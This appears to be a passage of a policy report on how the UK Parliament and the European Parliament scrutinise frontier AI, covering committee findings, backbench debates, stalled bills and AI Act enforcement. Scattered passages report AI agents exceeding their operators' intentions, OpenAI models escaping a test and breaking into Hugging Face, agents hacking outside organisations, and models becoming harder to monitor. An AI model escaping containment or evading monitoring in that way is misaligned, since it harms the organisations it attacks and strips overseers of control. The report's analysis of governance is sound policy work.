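Most of the ten gaps would need somebody with legal powers to fill them. The committee praises AISI's research but notes that it "is not a regulator". It says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or learn about incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The Commons science committee had found two and a half years earlier that access before release was a problem in practice.

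The government's defence, which Narayan gave in February, is that AISI's early testing works well alongside regulators who check compliance later. This argument has some merit. AISI has built up expertise that few governments have, and companies let it see at least some of their models early without being legally required to. If AISI could fine them, they might show it only what the law required. The committee seems to share this worry, because it wants to protect and strengthen the cooperation as well as go beyond it.

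One solution would be to leave AISI as an adviser and give the powers to another body, such as the new regulator that the human rights committee wants. That regulator would need to understand AISI's findings, so it would compete with AISI for the same few experts. The alternative is to rely on compulsion, as the EU has done with its AI Office, and accept that some companies will become less open.

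The disagreement is hard to settle from outside, partly because nobody has published which developers gave AISI access to which models and when. Naming the developers that refused, as the 2024 committee requested, would have supplied some of that evidence.

### The prime minister's answer

By convention the government has until about 18 January 2027 to reply to *Guardrails for growth*. The closest it has come to an answer so far was on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister a few times a year. Byrne, a member, published the transcript as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

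AISI had written to Burnham the day before, warning that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may come from victims getting better at recognising such attacks.

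He then set out four principles. Humans should keep control of AI at every level and be able to intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents rapidly. Independent experts, possibly based inside the companies, should verify that developers are managing the risks. Governments should aim to get the most good out of AI.

Byrne replied that these echoed his committee's report. The principles correspond fairly closely to the gaps on verification and incident reporting, and loosely to those on containment and the power to halt a model. They don't mention liability or whistleblowers. Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation about global guardrails, and they put no duty on any company. Byrne asked whether the developers would go along with them, and mentioned that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator published about the company's use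 of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that he had been talking to the companies directly, and that some of them wanted governments to intervene.

It is unclear how much the committee contributed to this. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, before Byrne's committee had heard any witnesses on safety, and he credited AISI and his conversations with the companies and other leaders. But seven weeks earlier, officials had told the same MPs that the government had no decision to report. Knowing that Byrne would be in the room on 30 November with a list of ten gaps gave the prime minister a reason to have something to say.

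## What have debates and backbench bills achieved in Britain?

Most MPs and peers don't sit on a committee that deals with AI, so they cannot question a company for an afternoon as Byrne's committee did, but they can ask for a debate or introduce a bill. Members did both several times between December 2025 and November 2026, and neither led to a law on frontier AI. Ministers' answers changed in the last few months of that period, but the debates may have had little to do with it.

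### Four debates in six months

The speaker counts include the minister, but leave out the chair and a government whip who rose only to remind peers of the time.

| Date and place | Secured by | Length | Speakers | What the member wanted | What the minister conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025, Westminster Hall | Iqbal Mohamed, independent | 90 minutes | 20 | An AI bill, and perhaps a select committee for AI | To tell Parliament the timing of any consultation |
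| 8 January 2026, Lords Grand Committee | Lord Fairfax, Conservative | 52 minutes | 13 | A ban on developing superintelligence in Britain, and an international one | That the government was still working out at what level to regulate |
| 29 January 2026, Lords Chamber | Lord Hunt, Labour | About an hour | 11 | An international moratorium on superintelligence | That the government might take further action |
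| 4 June 2026, Lords Grand Committee | Lord Holmes, Conservative | An hour | 18 | One AI law covering every sector | Nothing, but she gave a reason |

Mohamed limited his subject to AI that could directly harm or kill people, including by escaping human control, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes Hansard. So many members wanted to speak after him that the chair gave them only three minutes each. They talked about sign language, scams, novelists' copyright and AI lessons in primary schools. Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, described an AI copy of himself that he had offered to his constituents and just decided to shut down because it made more work for him. Of the twelve backbenchers who made speeches after Mohamed's, only Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, spent all his time on advanced AI.

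Kanishka Narayan then had eight minutes to answer everyone. He mentioned neither superintelligence nor loss of control. He offered to look at gaps in equality law, how chatbots handle health advice, and standards for AI sign language. These were his most specific offers, and they went to the members who had strayed furthest from the subject. The House agreed that it had "considered AI safety", a resolution that requires no action.

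The peers kept closer to the subject. Lord Fairfax wanted the government to ban superintelligence and say publicly that it could cause human extinction. But the speeches in the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026) overlap a good deal. Fairfax and Lord Goldsmith both quoted the 2023 statement on extinction risk by AI researchers and executives that Mohamed had read out in December. Baroness Cass said she could skip some of her quotations because the other peers had already heard them.

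Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted that day to ask whether regulating AI only where people use it gave the developers of general models "a free pass". Lord Leong, the minister replying, asked in return at which level the government should regulate, and said it was still trying to find out what was best. He added that he personally thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in one AI bill. Ministers usually read out a prepared text in these debates, but Leong had gone well beyond his.

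Ten peers, besides the minister, spoke in Lord Hunt's debate three weeks later (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Five wanted a moratorium or a ban, while the other five took the risks seriously but doubted that a moratorium was workable or wise. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought nobody could enforce one. Baroness Neville-Jones thought it was out of reach while Donald Trump was president, and Lord Markham worried that North Korea would carry on regardless. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, did not mention a moratorium in her reply. She said the government was "prepared to step up" but could not speculate about legislation.

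### Lord Holmes's bill

In November 2023 Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which would have set up an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators and required companies that use AI to appoint a responsible officer. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but the general election came before the Commons could consider it. He brought it back in March 2025, but it had not become law when the session ended in April 2026. The bill mostly concerned the use of AI by ordinary businesses and public bodies, so it would have done little about loss of control.

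Meanwhile he kept asking ministers for a government bill. In November 2025 he asked when they would publish a consultation and introduce a bill, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate* (2025) records. The minister could not confirm any timing, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

In his June debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), most speakers wanted legislation but disagreed about what kind. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, preferred a single regulator. Lord Harper, a Conservative, wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles. Lord Young, also a Conservative, thought more rules would favour big companies that could afford compliance departments. Baroness Harding complained that peers had to discuss all this in "two-minute soundbites".

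Lord Tarassenko proposed a different private member's bill, which would have made AISI an independent body set up by law. AISI is only a unit inside government, so ministers could repurpose it or shut it down at short notice. The bill fared badly in the ballot for places.

Harper used the last few minutes to ask Baroness Lloyd why the government had dropped its original plan to legislate. She answered that AI has too many applications for one approach, and that existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors. Two Labour peers, Baroness Alexander and Lord Watson, had already raised the familiar objection that sector-based rules do not cover a model still in development.

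### Ben Lake's debate

On the afternoon of 26 October, Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake would speak that evening. But the official agenda, the House of Commons' *Order Paper for Monday 26 October 2026* (2026), lists no debate on AI in either the chamber or Westminster Hall. The last item listed for the chamber was a half-hour debate on services for children in care. Nobody seems to have publicly explained the mismatch. The debate may have moved to a later date without the news site hearing of it, but that is a guess.

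Lake's debate was on the Commons agenda for 19 November, the day after the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on the gaps in British AI regulation. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called it the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber. That claim doesn't cover any debates in Westminster Hall, which doesn't count as the chamber.

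Lake planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence". He also wanted Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead international cooperation. In December he had asked for a new safety summit and a global prohibition on superintelligence, so the request for domestic law was new. Davies wrote before the debate and could not report the minister's reply.

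### The ten-minute rule and the Sobel bill

On most Tuesdays and Wednesdays, after questions and any ministerial statements, one backbencher may spend ten minutes making the case for a new law. An opponent may then speak for ten minutes, and the House decides whether the member can introduce the bill. This "ten-minute rule" slot appeals to members because more MPs and journalists are around than on a Friday. A member who succeeds names a date for the bill's second reading, its first full debate. The bill then joins a long queue for the thirteen Fridays a session that the House gives to private members' bills.

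Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, used the rule on 8 September to introduce the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers published a letter asking Andy Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement through the G20. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

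A British ban would affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but most other leading developers train their models abroad. So the bill's main value would probably be as a precedent. A prime minister who asks other countries for a treaty has a better case if Britain has already accepted the restriction.

Sobel's bill was down for second reading on Friday 13 November. There seems to be no public report of a debate that day, and the House most likely did not reach the bill. Bills whose sponsors did well in the annual ballot go first on the early Fridays, and debate stops at 2.30 pm. A clerk then reads out the titles of the remaining bills. If a single member shouts "object", the bill goes no further that day, and a government whip usually objects to bills that ministers oppose. The sponsor can name another Friday, but the bill can be blocked again in the same way.

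Even a bill that gets a debate can run out of time, because its opponents can keep talking until 2.30. To force a vote, supporters need at least 100 MPs to back ending the debate, on a day when many are in their constituencies. The signatories of the letter alone would not have given Sobel enough votes, because there were just over 70 of them and some were peers, who cannot vote in the Commons.

Some ten-minute rule bills become law, generally because nobody opposes them. In 2019, with government support, Parliament passed one that let national museums continue returning objects their owners had lost in the Nazi era. Sobel would need ministers to change their minds, or at least to stop objecting. If they wanted a ban, they could introduce their own bill and give it enough parliamentary time.

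### ControlAI's part

ControlAI was involved in nearly all of this. Fairfax, Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked it for its support, and Baroness Ritchie mentioned its briefings. In Westminster Hall, an MP noticed its staff in the public gallery, although Mohamed had prepared his speech with help from another group, PauseAI. ControlAI also published the September letter.

In January, Clement-Jones told the Lords that the campaign's proposals were a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a prohibition on dangerous capabilities, proof of safety before deployment, and licences for advanced AI. He said more than 100 parliamentarians backed the campaign, roughly 7 percent of the two Houses. Watson gave the same figure in June, so support may have levelled off, though "more than 100" could hide some growth.

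For a peer with little or no paid staff, a good briefing may determine whether she speaks at all. ControlAI's help has a drawback, because it campaigns for a conclusion it has already reached, and its briefings may be one reason the same quotations kept appearing. But the peers did not simply repeat what it wanted them to say, since opinion in Hunt's debate was evenly divided.

The campaign also shows how a debate can lead to later action. In January Fairfax asked for a British ban and an international one. By September there was a bill for the British ban, and a letter to the prime minister asked for both. Goldsmith and Foster, who had spoken in Fairfax's debate, signed the letter. It is hard to say whether the debates built this group of supporters or ControlAI had already assembled it and the debates gave its members somewhere to speak.

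### Did any of it move ministers?

No vote in these debates could have changed the law, and ministers mostly gave a prepared answer. Members who value debates reply that a minister has to prepare a position and state it on the record, where other members can use it against the government later. Debates also help members find allies. If debates influenced ministers too, their answers should have changed as the debates accumulated.

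Ministers' answers barely changed in the first six months, though in December Narayan mentioned a possible consultation. In February Leong told the Lords that the government would legislate "where necessary" (Parallel Parliament (2026)), and Westminster Brief reported a minister saying much the same in a Lords exchange on AI legislation. By June Lloyd was defending regulation at the point of use as the government's chosen approach.

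In January, Lloyd told Hunt that Britain was committed to a "context-based regulatory approach", with existing regulators dealing with most AI systems at the point of use. On 28 September, Lord Wood of Anfield used almost the same words when Goldsmith asked about the dangers of superintelligence. In between, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and the country had changed its prime minister. Wood's written answer, on UK Parliament's website, adds a phrase about "enabling targeted action where required".

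Narayan's language had changed by then. On 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced his bill, the minister made a written statement to the Commons, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). He reported that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended in several incidents over the summer, including one at AISI itself, and wrote that people's ability to control such systems had to advance along with the systems. Nine months earlier he had answered a debate on AI safety without raising the subject. He gave the incidents as a reason for the statement, and they are a much more likely cause of the change than anything a backbencher said in the spring.

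The next steps also took place mostly outside debates, so MPs could not interrupt Narayan. The steps came in his September letter to Byrne and his speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

Chatbots are a useful comparison, because members raised them in the same December debate. Narayan said then that the government would see what more it could do about them. In a later exchange reported by Westminster Brief, he told MPs that ministers had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to cover chatbots that were still unregulated. The debate deserves only some of the credit for this change in the law, because people had already come to harm and charities were also pressing their case. When an MP in that exchange asked Narayan to go beyond voluntary commitments on the gravest risks, he first pointed to regulation at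 the point of use.

The claim that debates build coalitions is easier to support. Excluding ministers, 32 peers spoke in the three Lords debates, and only Clement-Jones spoke in all of them, so interest went beyond a few enthusiasts. Ideas also spread among the peers. In January Harding suggested copying the Warnock committee, which in the 1980s worked out the ethics of research on human embryos before scientists could keep an embryo alive long enough to reach the committee's main limit on that research. Hunt praised the idea in his own debate and Tarassenko supported it. In February Tarassenko asked Leong for an expert commission on superintelligence, and Leong answered by describing AISI's tests. In June Harding was still asking why the government had not set up a commission. The idea had gained supporters, but no minister had taken it up.

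On 30 November, Burnham went further than any of his ministers had. By then the debates had been going on for almost a year, but the principles in the transcript that Byrne published did not include a ban on superintelligence and were much closer to the report by Byrne's committee than to Sobel's bill. The best evidence for the campaign's influence is that, in the same month that Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, the signatories had asked him to use Britain's presidency. He may well have made that promise without them, because Britain was due to chair the G20 anyway and rogue AI agents were in the news.

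## Why has the promised British AI law not reached Parliament?

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech on 17 July was vaguer, saying that the new Labour government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and the list of bills published with it did not include one on AI. By December 2026 ministers had still not introduced an AI bill.

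Whatever stopped the promised AI bill happened inside the government, because the bill has not been introduced and so has not had to compete for debating time or survive a vote.

### How the bill slipped

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, said the government would legislate the following year. Developers had voluntarily agreed to let AISI test their models. Kyle's fairly modest plan was to make those agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

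In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas but had delayed it until at least the summer to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of about a year, because ministers now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would also deal with copyright. This tied a short bill about a few companies to one of the angriest disputes in Parliament.

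The session ended in April 2026 without an AI bill, and the next began without one. When a peer asked in July when AI regulation would come, the minister mentioned a "regulation for growth Bill" and said the government would legislate "where we need to", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief.

### Five votes on copyright

In December 2024 the government consulted on a plan to let AI developers train their models on copyright works unless the owners opted out. About 3 percent of those who used the online form supported it, while 88 percent said developers should need a licence in every case. Anyone could reply, so these figures mostly reflect how well writers and musicians had organised.

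The Data (Use and Access) Bill was then going through the Lords. It dealt mainly with matters such as digital identity checks and the sharing of customer data. Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent peer, used it to propose that AI companies be required to disclose which works they had used. The government opposed her, arguing that it should settle the whole question after the consultation. Peers voted for versions of her proposal five times.

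| Lords vote, 2025 | For and against | What MPs did |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 145 to 126 | Removed the clauses in committee |
| 12 May | 272 to 125 | Rejected the amendment by 297 to 168 |
| 19 May | 289 to 118 | Rejected it by 195 to 124 |
| 2 June | 242 to 116 | Rejected it the next day |
| 4 June | 221 to 116 | Rejected it again, and peers gave way on 11 June |

In May the Commons rejected the amendment on the grounds that it would cost public money, a reason the Lords by convention does not contest. Kidron then proposed a different version. The bill became law on 19 June with a smaller concession, requiring the government to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months.

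The government published both on 18 March 2026, a day before the deadline. According to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), they led to a consultation on digital replicas of people, a taskforce on labelling AI content, a review of creators' tools for controlling their work online, and a working group for small creative organisations. None of these changes the law on AI training.

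Meanwhile the Lords Communications and Digital Committee had held its own inquiry and asked the government to rule out a new copyright exception for commercial AI, make large developers tell regulators what data they had used, and decide its policy within twelve months. The government replied on 15 May 2026 (UK Parliament, *Government response to the Committee's report 'AI, copyright and the creative industries'*, 2026). Ministers said that the law already required licences and that they no longer had a preferred reform, which meant that in seventeen months the government had abandoned its own plan without choosing another. They sympathised with the request for transparency but worried that it might be expensive for small companies or push training abroad.

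The dispute took up perhaps fifteen hours across both Houses, assuming nine or ten debates of an hour or two each, which was too little to crowd out an AI bill. It probably took up more of the time of Kyle's department, because the same ministers were responsible for copyright and AI safety. After five defeats, they also had a good reason to keep any AI bill away from the Lords, where peers could have added Kidron's clauses to it.

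Copyright had two advantages over the gravest AI risks. Authors and musicians knew that companies had used their work, so they could object themselves, and Kidron had a data bill to amend. Sexually explicit deepfakes also have identifiable victims. The manifesto promised to ban their creation in the same sentence that promised regulation of frontier developers, and Parliament made creating them a crime through the same data bill.

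### The reasons ministers gave

Ministers argue that strict rules would hurt growth by driving away investment. In the Lords debate of June 2026, published by Westminster Brief, a peer said that the United States fears falling behind China, while Britain fears holding back growth and points to Europe as a warning. The peer added that the government was willing to pass a cyber security law covering many sectors but hesitated to do the same for AI safety.

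That comparison also weakens the argument for leaving AI to sector regulators. A viscount pointed out in the July exchange that the cyber security law would add to the regulators' work, and asked whether they had the skills and money to take on AI as well. The minister replied that they could recover more of their costs through fees and get technical advice from the National Cyber Security Centre.

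Narayan gave a more surprising reason at Labour's party conference in the autumn. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made developing a frontier language model illegal. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

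The legal half of this argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks being sued by the copyright owner, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. The developer can also train lawfully on material it owns or has licensed. British copyright law does little about training abroad. Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain.

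Narayan's other point, about infrastructure, is true for now, but the government is trying to change that by investing in AI growth zones. It is also awkward that he relied on copyright law, because less than two years earlier the government's preferred policy had been to relax it.

The argument about the United States is the most serious, because Britain depends on American companies for most of its frontier models and for AISI's early access to them. In October 2026 The Straits Times, citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, but had since dropped the request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said the British government had spent weeks working with the companies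 and the US government to keep AISI's early access.

Ministers are right that Washington can cut off Britain's access. But it did this when Britain had no AI law, so holding back from legislation does not guarantee access. A law might still make the next interruption more likely or longer.

### The plan that lapsed

On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that ministers under Keir Starmer, prime minister until that July, had planned to require testing of frontier models before release but had let the plan lapse. The Guardian seems to have been the first to report this, and no other outlet seems to have confirmed it from its own sources. The report is plausible, since Kyle had talked publicly in 2024 about making the testing agreements binding. If the report is right, the government had at some point worked out what it wanted to regulate, so doubt about what to regulate is a poor explanation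 for the missing bill.

In a letter to Byrne dated five days later, Narayan (2026) confirmed that he had not written to his Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, so Byrne had presumably asked about such a letter. He wrote that existing institutions and rules had to be examined carefully as the technology developed. He did not mention compulsory testing or say whether the new government had inherited a plan for it.

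By then the department that would have taken the bill through Parliament no longer existed. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Dunlop calls Andy Burnham's decision to split it up a mistake. She argues that the old department could consider AI together with other technologies and the government's digital services, which now sit in a department where Narayan has no post. Such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, much of it in lost productivity. A bill also depends on officials who know the subject well enough to instruct the lawyers drafting it, and in August and September many of those officials were probably finding out which department they worked for.

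The split did not cause the delay, since the bill was already more than a year late when it happened. Moving AI policy to the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, may even have helped, as the government acted on AI more quickly in the three months after the split than in the two years before.

### A clause in the cyber bill

Ministers instead brought Parliament an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was introduced in November 2025 and is meant to protect services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security.

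Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how the bill's rules could cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks, for instance through near-miss reporting. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also announced work on how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and said a taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, was leading the wider effort.

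The government tabled its amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would set the details later in secondary legislation (rules they make under an Act), after consulting industry.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical comment piece, describes much broader powers. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests, and impose sanctions if it refused. The two accounts are compatible, because a power drafted for one purpose can often be used for others.

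Smith objected that the clause had arrived at the last stage for substantial amendments, which left Monday 26 October as the only real chance to examine it. The complaint is fair, because ministers had spent more than two years promising a bill that both Houses could have debated for months, then put some of its likely contents into a law about something else with a few days' notice.

Smith also feared that companies would keep their newest models out of Britain. He cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that 7 percent of model releases reached Britain later than the United States or not at all, compared with 11 percent for the EU. The EU has a general AI law and Britain does not, so the four-point gap suggests that such a law delays or prevents some releases but not most. The gap may understate the effect, because the EU could not fine the makers of general-purpose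 models until August 2026.

The clause also probably excludes incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, because a model still being tested inside its developer's offices does not supply a hospital or power station.

### International agreement first

Burnham told the United Nations on 22 September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted members to agree on shared principles and standards that would give governments "transparency and access", a phrase reported in Danish in B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). Stanciuc reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker.

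The content was slow to follow. On 27 November, in a written answer on UK Parliament's website, a Foreign Office minister said the government would give its priorities for AI security after the G20 summit in Miami in December. Three days later Burnham set out his four principles to the Liaison Committee. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) calls the proposed agreement the "Manchester Compact".

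Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home. The business committee had asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill two weeks earlier.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further in a BBC interview on 6 December, saying that testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no single country could pass such a law on its own (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He worried that Britain might regulate and then lose access to the models. Officials also feared that AISI would lose its early access if a new regulator were created. The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had just called for testing before release to become normal practice. Under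 Reynolds' position, that could happen only if companies agreed to it voluntarily.

Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It has the legal power to do so, but the dispute is about whether companies would accept the terms or leave. Britain is a valuable market but much smaller than the EU, which has already taken the risk of companies leaving.

The plan to act internationally first has a similar weakness. It needs the support of both the United States and China, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out, and the G20 cannot bind its members. Each country would still need its own law to make companies comply with any agreement. G20 leaders usually meet towards the end of the year, so a British bill that waited for their agreement would be unlikely to appear before 2028, and the next general election must take place by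 August 2029.

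## How has the European Parliament scrutinised advanced AI?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the kind of law that British ministers have put off. It puts duties on the companies that develop the most capable models, wherever those companies are based. The European Parliament helped write these duties and now has to monitor how the Commission applies them, with much weaker powers than it had as a legislator.

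### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

In 2020 Parliament set up a special committee on AI that could hold inquiries and make recommendations but not amend laws. It finished in March 2022, after eighteen months of inquiries. According to the press release carried by IEU Monitoring (2022), the committee wanted public debate to focus on AI's enormous potential to complement humans, and warned that the EU had fallen behind in the global race for technological leadership. The full Parliament backed the committee's text in May. In its own announcement, also on IEU Monitoring (2022), Parliament warned of mass surveillance and of profiling by authoritarian regimes and dominant technology platforms.

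The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses, setting strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as software that screens job applicants, and leaving most others alone. A model that can write poems, computer code and job references has no single use, so it had no obvious place in this scheme.

Members took until the end of 2021 to decide who would lead on the proposal. Euronews (2024) reports that committees argued over it, and that the internal market and civil liberties committees ended up sharing the work. Each appointed a rapporteur: Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who had chaired the special committee.

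In 2022 the two committees planned a joint vote for the end of September, as ActuIA reported, but members tabled more than 3,000 amendments and the vote slipped to May 2023. Under the original plan, they would have voted two months before ChatGPT's release, when few politicians had used a language model. They might still have covered general-purpose AI, because some members had already tabled amendments on it and national governments were discussing it, but the rules would probably have been less detailed. The Council settled its position a week after ChatGPT's release and left most of the detail on general-purpose AI for the Commission to work out later.

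Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Developers of all "foundation models", then the usual name for general-purpose models, would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, register their models in an EU database and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training. The risks were broad, and EUbusiness' *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI* (2023) gives the law's purpose as protecting health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy.

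Trilogues began the same day, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs call on Commission to involve Parliament in work on global rules*. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and asked for codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The negotiators settled the matter in a final trilogue of about 36 hours over three days in December.

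Parliament and the Council agreed that every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Only the developers of the most capable models would have to deal with "systemic risk". Parliament got its binding rules, but the strictest apply to only a handful of companies. The trilogues were held in private, so it is hard to tell which side gave up what.

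### The duties and the people who enforce them

According to ANSA (2025), the developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure against attack. These duties have applied since August 2025.

The AI Office has been able to enforce them only since August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported just before the powers took effect that the responsible unit had 36 staff. By late September it had about 40, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, but his newsletter mostly condenses other people's reporting.

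The break-in at Hugging Face was an awkward first case for the AI Office because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, as the New York Times article pointed out, and OpenAI's models had escaped from a test. The Act may still apply, however, because one of the models was Sol, which Stan describes as OpenAI's flagship, and a company that has already released a model must manage its systemic risks from then on. The question matters beyond this case, since British MPs identified the lack of rules on testing and internal use as one of the main gaps in the UK's framework.

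In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. By late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

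These are good questions, and the companies have a legal duty to answer them, unlike the ones Dame Chi Onwurah sent to a British minister in September. But the Commission is asking them, and the Act gives Parliament no right to see the replies.

### The working group

In the summer of 2024 the internal market and civil liberties committees formed a joint working group to monitor how the Commission was carrying out the Act. CADE's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation* reports that the committees were worried about how openly the AI Office was choosing its staff and what part civil society would play. Benifei and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, became the group's co-chairs, as Kroet (2024) reported that October. *Regulamento IA*, an unofficial copy of Parliament's page on the group, dates its first meeting to 24 October.

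*Échange interparlementaire* (Keuten, 2026), a report to the Belgian Chamber by a Belgian MP who attended one of the group's events, is the best public description of its work. According to the report, the group meets every month. Its members come from the two lead committees and three others, and include people who negotiated the Act. They have questioned staff of the AI Office, the drafters of two codes of practice, data protection authorities, industry and consumer groups.

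That is more regular contact with a regulator than most parliaments have on any technical subject. It also partly makes up for small committee staffs, because members who spent three years negotiating a law need less help questioning the officials who apply it.

Outsiders can see very little of the European Parliament's scrutiny of advanced AI. Its working groups meet mostly in private, according to Euronews, and the public record consists largely of short reports that the co-chairs make to their committees. In January 2025 Benifei told the internal market committee about a lack of transparency and resources, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources*. Officials may admit to a staff shortage more readily in private, but members can't easily use what they learn there to put pressure on the Commission in public.

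National governments have closer ties to the AI Office than Parliament does. Each has a representative on the AI Board, which advises the Commission on applying the Act, while Parliament has no seat. The Commission must report to Parliament on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, but it has until August 2028, two years after enforcement began.

The group must also cover the whole Act, and frontier AI is a small part of it. On 4 March 2026 it heard from the European Data Protection Supervisor, who supervises the EU institutions' own use of AI. His speech was published as Wiewiórowski (2026), *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*. On 15 April it invited national MPs to discuss regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under official supervision. Keuten told the meeting that politicians used the term mainly to attract attention. Benifei pointed out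 that by March only eight of the 27 member states had named the authority meant to be their main contact point under the Act, although the deadline had passed the previous August.

Those national authorities enforce most of the Act but not its rules on systemic risk, so the time the group spends on them does little to address the gravest dangers. The work is still sensible, because most countries have not prepared to enforce the Act, and that would be a serious problem for Parliament with any law.

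### The dispute over the Code of Practice

The Act sets out the systemic-risk duties in a few general sentences. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models turns them into procedures, and companies that sign and follow the Code can use it to show that they are obeying the law. Independent experts wrote the Code for the AI Office between the autumn of 2024 and July 2025. Parliament had no formal role in the drafting, so members had to ask for one.

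In July 2024 Benifei and other MEPs wrote to the AI Office asking it to include civil society and academics in the drafting (ANSA, *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses*, 2024). According to MLex, they later asked for a list of the participants and a chance to give the chairs their views on the first draft. These requests suggest that MEPs had little control over how the detail of their own law was written.

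The main dispute was over the third draft, which the Commission published on 11 March 2025. It had 16 commitments on safety and security for models with systemic risk, as LexisNexis' *Commission experts publish third draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes. Companies would have to assess a short list of the gravest risks, plus harmful manipulation. They could choose whether to consider others listed in an appendix, including many risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

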